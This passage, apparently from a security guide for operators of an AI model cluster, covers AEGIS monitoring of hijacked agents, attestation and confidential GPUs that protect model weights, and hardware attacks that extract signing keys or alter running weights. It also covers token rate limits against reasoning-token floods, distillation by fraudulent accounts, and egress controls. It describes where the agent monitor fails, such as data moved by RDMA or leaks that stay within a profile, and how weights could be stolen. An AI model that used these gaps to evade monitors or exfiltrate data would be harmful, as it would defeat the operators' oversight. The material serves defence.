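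In the simulation, AEGIS detected all four attacks, while a network filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two. A method that looked for unusual behavior by individual agents caught none. Each of four specialized checks in AEGIS was needed to detect one of the attacks, and a profile that only restricted file paths missed them all. One of these checks searches for known patterns of malicious instructions and is off by default. Without it, AEGIS would have caught three of the four attacks.

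Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defense, so real attackers may find methods the researchers did not consider. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, even if those actions were a random sample of real work.

A hijacked agent can also do harm within its profile. If it is allowed to read the training data and send 1 GB a day to its model provider, it can leak up to 1 GB of that data each day without violating the profile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles and recommend that people review them where security matters most. They also assume that the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler are trustworthy. Because the monitor watches calls to the operating system, it would probably miss data that an agent moved by RDMA.

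In the example cluster, the operator could have the training team's agents use the model on the serving engines instead of an outside provider. The agents would then not need internet access to use their language model, and a firewall could block the channel that worries Li and colleagues most.

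## Checking a machine before it receives model weights

In the example cluster, the storage service sends the 1 TB of weights to any program that can prove it is the serving engine. That proof does little to protect the weights if a server administrator can copy the engine's memory. A model owner who does not fully trust the people running the hardware needs evidence about the machine itself, including what software it has loaded and whether outsiders can read its memory.

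NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* starts from the same three-way "Trust Dilemma" between model owners, operators and users that Guo and Tomlinson describe. If the company in the example rents its 64 servers, its customers have to trust both the provider, which could read their prompts, and the company, which could misuse them.

### Why encrypted weights become readable

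Encryption on disk protects the weights if someone steals the disk, and mutual TLS protects them on their way to the engine. But GPUs cannot yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the engine has to decrypt them first. They then stay readable in memory for as long as the engine runs, which may be months. Anyone who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can copy them from there.

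Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, call this the "data-in-use" gap. They add that an attacker with such access could rewrite a prompt in memory after the gateway's filters have approved it.

A trusted execution environment closes much of the gap. In both Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. The host can start and stop this confidential virtual machine but cannot read its memory.

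*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary confidential virtual machines protect only the processor's memory. This is not enough for an AI model, because its weights are mostly in GPU memory, which the hypervisor can still reach. The owner therefore also needs GPUs with a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. On the Blackwell servers in the tests below, it also encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs.

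### How the key reaches the engine

NVIDIA's design uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod (a container or small group of containers) in its own lightweight confidential virtual machine. The model stays encrypted until the machine passes a check based on measurements, which are short fingerprints computed from pieces of software. Changing a single byte of the software changes its measurement.

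| Step | What happens | Whom the model owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | The owner encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key elsewhere | Its own staff and its key management system |
| 2. Start | Kubernetes starts the engine in a confidential virtual machine, which downloads the encrypted model and signed software | The operator, but only to keep the job running |
| 3. Evidence | An attestation agent inside the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and GPU and sends them to a key broker | The makers of both chips, and the secrecy of the chips' signing keys |
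| 4. Comparison | An attestation service compares the reports with the owner's rules and a list of known-good measurements | Whoever runs the service and maintains the list |
| 5. Release | The key broker gives the agent a token, which the agent exchanges for the key | Whoever runs the broker |
| 6. Decryption | The engine decrypts the weights in protected memory | The developers of all the software in the virtual machine |

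In the fourth step, the attestation service may forward the reports to the manufacturers' own services, such as NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or Intel Trust Authority. The owner then depends on those companies to answer honestly and to keep their services online whenever a new engine starts.

The design prevents the operator from reading the model only if the operator does not also control the key broker, the attestation service or the list of measurements. A provider that ran all of these for its customers could approve an unprotected machine and give it the key. A company that rents servers from a provider should run these services itself or use a third party.

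The signature proves which software the machine loaded, but a person has to decide whether that software belongs on the approved list. NVIDIA's claim that the hardware "mathematically proves" that the environment is secure is therefore too strong.

When the serving team updates vLLM to fix a flaw, somebody has to add the new version's measurement to the list and remove the old one. If the old measurement stays on the list, the operator can start the old version, let it pass the check and receive the key, and then use the known flaw to get the weights out. Measurements of old firmware have to be removed for the same reason.

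The other two parties gain less than the model owner. The provider gets the stronger isolation of virtual machines but can no longer look inside them. Security tools that scan the host's memory, such as NVIDIA's Argus, would probably find only encrypted data.

A customer who sends prompts can also check the evidence, but a matching measurement shows only that the engine is the one the company published. Attestation would still succeed if that engine saved prompts and sent them to the company. To know what the software does with the data, the customer needs the source code or an auditor who has read it.

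### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA lists several risks that the design does not cover. The first is a flaw in the application, because an attacker who takes over the serving engine is already inside the protected environment.

The operator can also refuse to start a job, or can stop one at any time. Confidential computing protects secrets from an operator but cannot make the operator provide a service. In a dispute over payment, the provider in the example could shut down all 64 servers even though it could not read the model.

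The protection does not cover network connections between applications, which have to set up their own secure channels. By default, vLLM does not encrypt its internal traffic, so when a model is too large for one server and is split over two, customers' KV caches and partial results cross the network in readable form, even if both servers have passed the check. A training job that writes a checkpoint to an ordinary disk also puts a readable copy of the model outside the protected memory, unless it encrypts the file first.

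NVIDIA also excludes software-only isolation, so an operator can't get the same guarantees by running Confidential Containers on servers without the necessary hardware.

### How much it slows a model down

Two tests measured how confidential computing affects performance on different generations of NVIDIA GPUs, both with Intel TDX. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla, rented a server with one Hopper GPU from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They work for Confidential.ai, so their test is less independent.

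| Test | GPUs | Model and setup | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 2.8% and 3.6% in two tests |
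| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang serving engine as shipped, without CUDA graphs | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | The same workload with CUDA graphs and patches | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training in-house models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, dividing the difference between the ordinary and confidential results by the confidential result. The percentages in the table use the ordinary result as the denominator, so they show how much capacity an operator loses by turning confidential mode on. The researchers fixed the request rate and do not report batch sizes, the number of requests the GPU processed together.

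In one test, customers waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token from the confidential server, but this figure is probably a poor guide to a normal service. The test sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, while the same server completed at most about 1.5 per second in a second test, so most of the wait must have been time in a growing queue. In the second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the confidential server completed about 10% to 17% fewer requests per second. With the larger model, it also reached its limit earlier, at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. An operator who measures only a lightly loaded server could therefore buy too few GPUs.

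Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown on Blackwell to communication. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command from the CPU travels over an encrypted channel. Launching one small program on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and generating a token can take hundreds of launches. The extra time doesn't depend on batch size, so larger batches spread it over more tokens.

CUDA graphs avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches and submitting it as one. In an artificial test with a batch of eight and 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph but only 1.04 times as long with one. Slower launches account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added without the graph, so something else must have contributed. Using CUDA graphs is still sound advice, because the graph removed nearly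 all of the added time.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Every exchange over NVLink must be encrypted, and the overhead grows with the amount of data. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to these exchanges. For serving, they suggest spreading a model over no more GPUs than it needs. MiniMax-M2.7 ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed on four GPUs, with about half the slowdown from confidentiality protections.

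NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches up to 98% of normal performance. The Blackwell results make this plausible for a well-tuned server, but an operator who turns on confidential mode without changing the serving software could lose a third of the server's capacity.

Loading the model also takes longer, because the processor encrypts data for each GPU on a single core, at about 10 GB per second. If the example's engine spread its 1 TB over eight GPUs, the transfer from the processor would take at least 12.5 seconds. Starting the confidential virtual machine adds more time, which Bodea and colleagues measured at about 18 seconds for a single AI agent. These delays hardly matter for an engine that runs for weeks, but they would matter for agents that each run for a minute.

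Neither benchmark covers traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid expect RDMA to be harder to combine with confidential computing, and their 10% to 13% slowdown for training comes from one server. Training on 32 servers would also require protecting the gradients that cross the GPU fabric, so the slowdown could be larger.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

The key broker relies on signatures from the processor, so anyone who obtains the processor's signing key can forge the evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from an Intel server. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and physical access to place a device between a memory module and the motherboard. The researchers built their device for less than $1,000.

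An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine look like a confidential one. The broker then releases the model's key to that machine, and the attacker can read the weights in ordinary memory. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because an attacker can run AI workloads unprotected while presenting evidence that protection is on.

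TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. A few weeks earlier, a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published Battering RAM, which uses a device costing about $50 to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with older DDR4 memory. Both attacks require physical access.

Intel and AMD replied to TEE.fail that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their protections, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Researchers who build on the technology often exclude physical attacks too, as Bodea and colleagues do for their system. Amanna and Shinde, who work at Google Cloud, claim more protection than the manufacturers do, writing that trusted execution environments keep data safe even from physical hardware attacks.

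The exception for physical attacks matters most to a company that rents its servers, because the provider it wants protection from keeps them in its own building. Confidential computing still helps against a provider's administrator who works remotely, or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. It helps much less if the provider, or a government with power over it, is willing to open a server.

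A single forged report is enough for an attacker to steal the model, since every engine receives the same weights. The attacker could forge it with a key extracted from a server they bought, without ever entering the provider's building. The owner can prevent this by having the broker accept evidence only from a list of known processors. The attacker would then have to open one of the cluster's 64 servers, which locks, cameras and seals may help protect.

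### Why firmware needs its own check

Many companies verify a model by computing a checksum of its files before loading them, but the checksum cannot detect later changes in memory. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this problem. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration.

The attackers changed a running model's weights remotely. 何 (2026) writes in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a news report from Taiwan, that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users do not notice it.

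*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium on the "integrity gap" between the files a company has verified and the state that produces the answers. Any component with enough privileges can change that state after the check. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists memory controllers, management processors and other devices among the possible routes, but describes the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target.

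Small changes in a model's behavior are especially dangerous because they may go unnoticed. Eclypsium describes GPUHammer, a Rowhammer-style attack on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU that reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An operator would soon notice a failure that large, but a coding model that only occasionally recommends an unsafe software package could stay in service for months.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells software that checks the components and firmware of AI servers. Less than a year before the demonstration, it also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's Inception program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). Two outside hardware security experts endorsed the results, according to 何. An NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block these routes.

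NVIDIA's response is reasonable for attacks from the host's operating system, which confidential computing is designed to keep out. It is less reassuring for the processor and GPU firmware, because that firmware is part of the protection. If an attacker replaces it with a malicious version, the memory protections may fail. The attestation service therefore has to compare both firmware and software measurements, and reject versions with known flaws.

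Servers can collect these measurements as they start. In measured boot, each piece of firmware computes the fingerprint of the next piece before running it and records the result in a security chip. The chip can later sign the record for a remote verifier. A related feature, Secure Boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature. Wang and colleagues ran their test with Secure Boot off, so their speed results are for a configuration that a careful operator would not use for valuable weights.

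The baseboard management controller (BMC) needs a separate check because the evidence in NVIDIA's design comes from the processor and GPU. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports BMC flaws that could give attackers control of the hardware. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC firmware, including one that lets an attacker bypass the login. An attacker who installs malicious firmware through the BMC can keep control even after the operator erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system.

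This evidence describes the machine at one moment. If an attacker takes over the engine an hour after it received the key, the earlier report remains valid and the weights are already in memory. The owner can demand new evidence every few hours and cut off machines that fail, but measurements taken at startup will not reveal an attack that changes only the running program. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

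### Owning the hardware or renting it

A company that owns its servers already controls the building, the hypervisor and the administrators' accounts. It should start with firmware checks, Secure Boot and a protected management network, which have almost no effect on speed. It can then add confidential mode, which protects the weights from the company's own administrators and from an attacker who takes over a host.

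Attestation can also enforce the previous section's rule that two people must approve any change to the serving engine's code. If an employee secretly altered the engine, its measurement would change and the broker would refuse to release the key. This works only if no one who can change the code can add measurements to the list alone.

Suppose the serving team uses 256 of the example's 512 GPUs. At a 3% loss, it would need about 8 more GPUs to keep producing 100,000 tokens per second. At the losses measured on the H100, it would need roughly 45 to 54 more. Buying 8 more GPUs seems reasonable to protect a model that cost many millions to train. If the owner would have to buy 45 or more, and has few administrators and good physical security, it might do better to spend the money on other protections.

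Attestation matters more to a company that rents servers, because it cannot choose or supervise the provider's staff. Without attestation, those staff could read a copy of the model on every server that loads it. A renter with valuable weights should accept even the higher cost, keep the key broker outside the provider's control, and choose a provider whose physical security it can inspect. If the renter fears the provider itself, or the government of the country where the servers are, it should keep its most valuable models on its own hardware.

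A renter that serves a model anyone can download doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it may still want confidential mode to protect its customers' prompts. It needs the firmware checks either way, because an attacker could alter a public model's answers as easily as a secret one's.

The decision is harder for training. Even with the 10% to 13% slowdown measured on one server, a 30-day run would take about three to five days longer. A renter would also have to test the job on several servers first to learn how much more delay the network adds.

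## Limiting what users' requests may consume

Even when a customer's credentials are valid and the engine's machine has passed every check, the customer's prompts can use so much of the engine's capacity that other customers get no answers. The customer may be an attacker, someone using a stolen key, or an honest user whose program has a bug.

### Why counting requests fails

Web services often limit each customer to a fixed number of requests per minute. This works if requests need about the same amount of computation, but the computation a language model needs for a request depends on the request's length. A customer sending 60 requests a minute consumes 6,000 tokens a minute if each request uses 100 tokens, and 6 million if each uses 100,000. *Flow Control*, part of the documentation for llm-d, an open-source project for running models on many servers, concludes that a fixed request limit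 either leaves GPUs idle or lets customers overload them.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the prompt. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) showed that short prompts that read like normal questions can make such models produce about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average. The detectors it tested missed more than 98% of these prompts. In a simulated service where 10% of requests were malicious and answers could run to 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. According to *ThinkTrap* (2025), even a strict limit such as ten requests per minute admits a slow, steady stream of requests like these.

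Operators can limit four quantities:

| Limit | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of small requests, repeated login attempts | A few very long requests |
| Tokens per minute | Each customer's share of GPU work | Differences in cost between tokens |
| Simultaneous requests | GPU memory, since each request in progress fills part of the KV cache | A customer who keeps a few requests running all day |
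| Spending per day or month | Losses from a stolen key | A short burst that fills the cluster before the budget runs out |

Token counts only approximate the resources a request consumes. An engine can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time, and each new token takes longer when the conversation before it is long. An operator can allow for this by setting separate limits for input and output.

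A spending limit works on a longer timescale than a limit on tokens per minute. If output tokens cost $10 per million, a thief who generates 20,000 per second with a stolen key costs the key's owner $720 an hour. A per-minute limit might never stop the thief, but a monthly spending limit of $5,000 would do so after about seven hours.

Gateways for language models increasingly limit what users' requests may consume. vLLM's *Introducing Kinference* (2026) presents a control plane from Buoyant that limits token rates and records each tenant's usage and costs.

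### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* per second until it is full. In this example, a request uses one permit for each output token of the model, and it may proceed only if the bucket holds enough permits.

A customer starts with at most *b* permits and receives at most *rt* more in *t* seconds, so it can use no more than *b* + *rt* tokens in that time. Suppose one tenant of the example cluster has a rate of 20,000 tokens per second and a capacity of 200,000. In one minute, the tenant can use up to 200,000 + 20,000 × 60 = 1.4 million tokens. Over a whole day, the initial 200,000 add little to the total, so the average can barely exceed 20,000 per second.

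The capacity determines how large a burst the tenant may send after a quiet period. A simple counter that resets every minute limits bursts less well, because a tenant allowed 1.2 million tokens a minute could use them all just before the reset and another 1.2 million just after.

Five tenants with this limit would together average the cluster's full 100,000 tokens per second. But if all five had full buckets, they could request 7 million tokens in a minute, and the cluster can produce only 6 million. Buckets alone therefore don't prevent overload unless the operator promises less than the cluster can deliver, which leaves some GPUs idle whenever a tenant sends few requests.

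A cluster with several gateways also needs a shared count. If each of four gateways kept its own bucket for the tenant, the tenant could spread its requests across them and get four times the intended rate.

### Charging for an answer of unknown length

When a request arrives, the gateway can count its input tokens but cannot determine how long the answer will be. It can only look up the maximum length, which the customer or the operator has set.

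The safest method is to deduct the maximum number of tokens a request may produce from the tenant's bucket at the start, then return the unused tokens when the answer ends. This can be very restrictive. If each request may produce 32,000 tokens, the tenant's full bucket allows only six requests at once, even if most answers have 500 tokens.

Deducting tokens after each request finishes avoids this but can leave a tenant's bucket far below zero. A tenant with a full bucket could start 1,000 requests at once and use 32,000 tokens on each, or 32 million in total. The bucket would then need about 26 minutes without new requests to return to zero, but service to other customers would already have suffered.

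As a compromise, the gateway can charge an estimate, such as the average length of the tenant's recent answers, and correct the charge while the engine produces the answer. It admits no new requests while the tenant's balance is below zero. The gateway also needs a limit on simultaneous requests, because an attacker can send short requests to lower the estimate and then switch to long ones. With at most 50 requests in progress, the tenant could use no more than 1.6 million tokens before its balance reflected them.

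The limiter has to count hidden reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer, or it will miss most of the computation in attacks like those of Liu and colleagues. It should also count partial answers. If it restores a customer's full allowance after a disconnection, an attacker can disconnect just before each answer ends and use the GPUs without using up the allowance.

Most of the prompt tokens from the coding agent that Peng and colleagues studied came from the cache, so a limiter that counted them in full would greatly overstate the engine's work. Counting cached tokens at a lower rate is fairer, but it reveals what is in the cache, just as the timing attack does, so the operator should first give each tenant a separate salt.

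### When demand exceeds capacity

Suppose the example cluster can produce 100,000 tokens per second and demand rises to 130,000. If the gateway queues the excess, 1.8 million tokens of work are waiting after one minute, and a new request has to wait 18 seconds. After ten minutes, the wait is three minutes. If demand then falls to 80,000, the queue shrinks by only 20,000 tokens per second, so the cluster needs another 15 minutes to clear it.

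A queue can therefore absorb a short burst but not a lasting shortage. To keep the wait bearable, the gateway must refuse some requests on arrival, a practice called admission control. Refusing a request early uses almost no resources and avoids wasting GPU time on an answer that arrives after the customer has given up.

When demand exceeds a cluster's capacity, the gateway can use priorities to decide which requests wait. If the cluster can process 100,000 tokens per second, and demand is 60,000 for live conversations and 70,000 for overnight document processing, the gateway can serve all the conversations and give the remaining 40,000 to the documents. Under this strict rule, document processing would stop completely if the conversations grew to fill the cluster. An operator who has promised to finish the documents by morning therefore needs to reserve some capacity for them.

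Load shedding means dropping some work to protect the rest, usually starting with the lowest priority. The gateway should tell refused customers when to try again, and their programs should wait longer after each refusal. The waits should also vary randomly, so that thousands of programs don't retry at the same moment and cause another overload.

Some gateways send excess requests elsewhere. One of Kinference's example rules stops using a local engine when more than two prompts are waiting for it, and sends requests to an outside provider if no local engine is free. An attacker who floods the cluster could run up the operator's bill, and other customers' prompts would leave the cluster. Another example rule keeps prompts with personal data inside the cluster, but only if a classifier recognizes them. The outside provider also has limits. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant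 Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) proposes a system that divides such limits fairly among tenants. The system uses configured values because it cannot observe the provider's count.

### Flow control in Kubernetes

The Gateway API Inference Extension is an official Kubernetes project that connects gateways to groups of serving engines. A component called the endpoint picker chooses an engine for each request, and its flow-control layer holds requests back when the engines are full. Kubernetes' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the project has moved its picker to llm-d and now supplies only a lightweight one for testing. Operators who want flow control therefore have to get it from llm-d or a product built on it.

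A request passes through llm-d's flow control as follows:

1. The gateway authenticates the customer and adds two headers to the request, one with the tenant's name and one with the type of traffic, which determines its priority.
2. The picker places the request in a queue for that tenant and priority.
3. The picker selects the highest priority level that has requests waiting, then a tenant within it, then one of that tenant's requests.
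4. It checks whether the engines have room. If they don't, the request waits.
5. Once there is room, the picker chooses an engine, preferably one that already has the beginning of the prompt in its cache.

A customer gets error 429 (too many requests) if the queue is full, and error 503 if the request waits too long.

Red Hat (2026) describes how one version of the picker measures whether there is room. For each engine, it divides the number of waiting requests and the percentage of the KV cache in use by their thresholds, and takes the higher result as the engine's score. It then averages the scores. The default thresholds in Kubernetes' *Flow Control Layer User Guide*, written before the move, are five waiting requests and a cache that is 80% full. An engine with four waiting requests and a cache that is 60% full has results of 0.8 and 0.75, so it scores 0.8. A second engine with six waiting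 requests and a nearly empty cache scores 1.2. The average is 1.0, so the picker starts holding requests.

These measurements arrive with a delay, so a sudden burst may get through before the picker reacts. Another version counts the requests in progress. This count is available immediately, but it does not show when a few long requests are filling the memory.

An operator can also set a lower ceiling for less important traffic, which reserves some capacity for urgent requests. If that isn't enough, an optional feature ends low-priority requests that are already running, starting with the most recent. Customers then have to resend them, so this suits batch jobs better than conversations.

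Several settings affect whether tenants get this protection:

- **Who writes the headers.** llm-d's developers warn that customers must not set their own tenant name or priority. The gateway has to remove these headers from incoming requests and add its own. The header names changed with the move to llm-d. If a gateway still sends the old name for the tenant and the picker does not recognize it, all tenants with the same priority share one queue.
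- **How tenants share.** The default policy in the Kubernetes guide serves requests in order of arrival, whoever sent them, so one tenant can fill the queue. Operators have to choose the round-robin policy to give tenants equal turns.
- **How long the queue is.** llm-d's version 0.9 introduced defaults of 60 seconds of waiting and 5,000 requests per priority level. If answers average 2,000 tokens, the example cluster would need 100 seconds to work through 5,000 of them, so many customers would wait a minute and then get an error. A limit of 3,000 would fit better.
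- **What happens if the picker fails.** llm-d's standard setup sends requests straight to the engines, without any queueing or priority. The alternative is to refuse them.

Round-robin gives tenants equal numbers of requests, so a tenant whose requests take 32,000 tokens each would get about a hundred times as much GPU work per turn as one whose requests take 300. A scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter divides capacity by tokens instead, but it has to run inside the engine, where it can count them.

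Flow control also doesn't slow anyone down while GPUs are free. This is efficient, but someone with a stolen key could use the idle cluster all night, so the operator still needs token buckets and spending limits for each tenant.

Red Hat tested flow control with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B model on H100 GPUs. When demand exceeded capacity, customers in the top three priority levels mostly waited less than a second for the first token, while batch requests waited far longer. In another test, one of three tenants with equal priority sent a large burst of requests, and its requests slowed down much more than those of the other two. These results support the design, but Red Hat sells a product that includes flow control, and its article shows most of the results in charts without exact figures. Neither test included an attacker who deliberately sent unusually long requests.

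Vendors' more impressive figures usually measure routing. Kubernetes (2025) reported lower delays at loads above 400 to 500 requests per second because its picker chose less busy engines. Buoyant reported that Kinference cut the median time to the first token by 95% on one type of work, mainly by sending requests to engines that already had the right text in their cache. Both results are useful for planning capacity but provide little evidence of whether one tenant can starve another.

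The software is also changing quickly, so operators should check that flow control is active in the version they have installed. Red Hat made flow control generally available in August 2026, when operators still had to switch it on, according to llm-d's documentation. llm-d (2026) released version 1.0 in October and lists service for multiple tenants among its main additions.

### Caps on a single request

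A single request can use a lot of capacity. The parameter `n` in vLLM's programming interface sets the number of separate answers to a prompt, and by default vLLM allows up to 16,384. At 500 tokens per answer, a request for the maximum would produce 8.2 million tokens and could occupy the whole example cluster for 82 seconds, yet a request counter would count it as one request. vLLM's *Security* page suggests a maximum of 64 or 128 for public services. A request for 64 answers would occupy the cluster for about a third of a second. The limiter also has to multiply the maximum answer length by `n` when it reserves tokens.

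The maximum answer length matters just as much. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, the share of computing time used by malicious requests fell from 64.3% to 27.4%. A 4,000-token cap would also cut off many legitimate answers to hard problems, so an operator might apply it only to new or free accounts.

Images, audio and other files can exhaust memory before the model does any work. An attacker can compress a huge image into a small file or lie about its contents, so vLLM limits the decoded size as well as the download:

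| Input | vLLM's default limit |
|---|---|
| One download from a link | 256 MB |
| One decoded image | About 179 million pixels |
| One compressed audio file | 25 MB |
| Decoded audio | 600 seconds and 256 MiB |
| Vectors that the customer supplies in place of text or media | 2 GiB after expansion |

Decoded audio has two limits because an attacker can forge the sampling rate in the file's header, so that a file appears to last a few seconds but decodes to gigabytes of data. The last limit covers mostly empty tables, which a few hundred bytes can describe but which take up hundreds of gigabytes when the server writes them out in full.

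These limits apply to each file, so the operator also has to limit the number of files. In the example cluster, about 49 downloads per second of 256 MB each would fill the external link, and a limiter that counts only output tokens would not detect them. An operator trying to forbid a type of input might set its limit to zero, but zero turns any of these limits off.

Some attacks take effect before the server has checked who is calling. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026), an advisory published in July, describes how someone without an account could exhaust a vLLM server's memory with a single request that had an extremely large header. It rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. Token limits and API keys don't prevent this attack, because the server runs out of memory while still reading the request.

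vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1. Few well-maintained servers should still have it, since vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was already out by late August 2026. A reverse proxy that limits header sizes also prevents the attack, and Nginx by default rejects any header longer than 8 KB.

### Keeping the control plane available

Administrative interfaces need limits too. Suppose a training team's faulty script submits 50,000 jobs to Kubernetes just as an administrator discovers that an attacker has taken over a serving engine. If the administrator's command to delete the engine must wait behind those jobs, the attacker gains time to copy the weights.

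Kubernetes limits requests with API Priority and Fairness, which has been enabled by default since version 1.20. With standard settings, its API server handles up to 600 requests at a time. It sorts requests into priority levels by who sent them and what they ask for, and gives each level a share of the 600 places. Programs with ordinary service accounts share about 245 places and people with ordinary logins share about 49, though a busy level can borrow unused places from other levels. Within a level, each user's requests go to a few of the available queues, so a user who floods their own queues is unlikely to block all of another user's.

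In the example, the script runs under a service account and the administrator uses a personal login, so the command gets through. The protection is weaker if the flood comes from a colleague's stolen login, because both logins then share the same 49 places. The operator can create a separate priority level for emergency administrators. Kubernetes exempts the group `system:masters` from all these limits, but its members also bypass permission checks, so it is a poor choice for everyday accounts.

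API Priority and Fairness limits how many requests the server handles at once, but not how many jobs it accumulates. Even if the script submits its 50,000 jobs slowly, they can fill the control plane's database and keep the scheduler busy. Kubernetes can cap each team's number of jobs, and Slurm has similar caps for each user. Slurm can also use a token bucket to limit the rate of each user's commands, though administrators have to turn this on.

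In an emergency, an administrator can delete a container without needing the scheduler. Starting a clean replacement does require the scheduler to find a place for it, and the replacement may wait behind the flood of requests unless it has a higher priority. If Kubernetes doesn't respond at all, the administrator can still switch the server off through its BMC, provided that the management network does not depend on Kubernetes.

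### Rate limits against model copying

Rate limits are a weak defense against distillation because a large customer might buy as many answers as it takes to train an imitation. DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models, released in January 2025, on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with the full model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the tenant with 20,000 tokens per second could collect 800,000 examples in about 56 hours.

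A lower limit on each account helps only if the attacker cannot open more accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few days, so a limit on each account would probably not have stopped such a campaign. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies.

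To limit an attacker who uses many accounts, an operator has to look for connections between them, such as shared payment details, similar prompts or coordinated timing, and apply one limit to the whole group. Low limits for new accounts give the operator more time to do this. If detection takes a week, an account limited to 200 tokens per second can collect 121 million tokens, compared with 12 billion at 20,000 per second. An attacker with a hundred accounts at the lower limit could still collect 12 billion.

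Some copying of a model takes so few requests that a rate limit won't stop it. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. They used detailed information about token probabilities. OpenAI and Google responded by changing what their interfaces offered. An operator that doesn't need to provide such information should leave it out.

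Strict limits also harm legitimate customers. The developer in the study by Peng and colleagues used about 32 million prompt tokens a day for ordinary programming. Researchers who test a model on thousands of questions, or companies that translate an archive, may look even more like someone collecting training data. A limit low enough to slow down a distiller with thousands of accounts would make the service useless to these customers.

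The serving team would do better to start new accounts with modest limits and raise them as customers build a payment history or verify their identity. Verification requires customers to give up some privacy and excludes people who cannot provide the documents, so it makes most sense for very high limits. Heavy users also need a way to request a higher limit before they reach their current one, and a person who can respond quickly when an automatic check wrongly groups their account with an attacker's.

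## Limiting where data may leave and how fast

To keep stolen model weights from leaving the cluster, the operator can restrict which outside addresses its machines may contact and how much data they may send. Token limits don't prevent this theft. They cap how much work customers can demand from the GPUs, but a thief who has taken over a serving engine can copy the weights from its memory without using any tokens.

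### Allowing only named destinations

Many companies' firewalls block unexpected incoming connections but let machines inside connect to almost any outside address. In a cluster that holds valuable weights, the firewall should also block outgoing connections, except those from a proxy that connects only to destinations on an approved list.

Suppose a training job needs a dataset from a university's website. The job sends the proxy a request to connect to that site. The proxy checks the job's workload identity, finds the site on the training team's list, looks up its address and opens the connection. It also records which job connected, when, and how many bytes went each way. If malicious code in the job tries a different site, the proxy refuses and logs the attempt. If the code tries to connect without the proxy, the firewall drops its packets.

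The list of outside destinations a serving engine may connect to can be empty. The gateway opens the connections to the engine, and a firewall that tracks connections can let the engine reply without letting it start new ones. An engine that fetches images from customers' links needs outside access, but the serving team could give that job to a separate server that holds no model weights.

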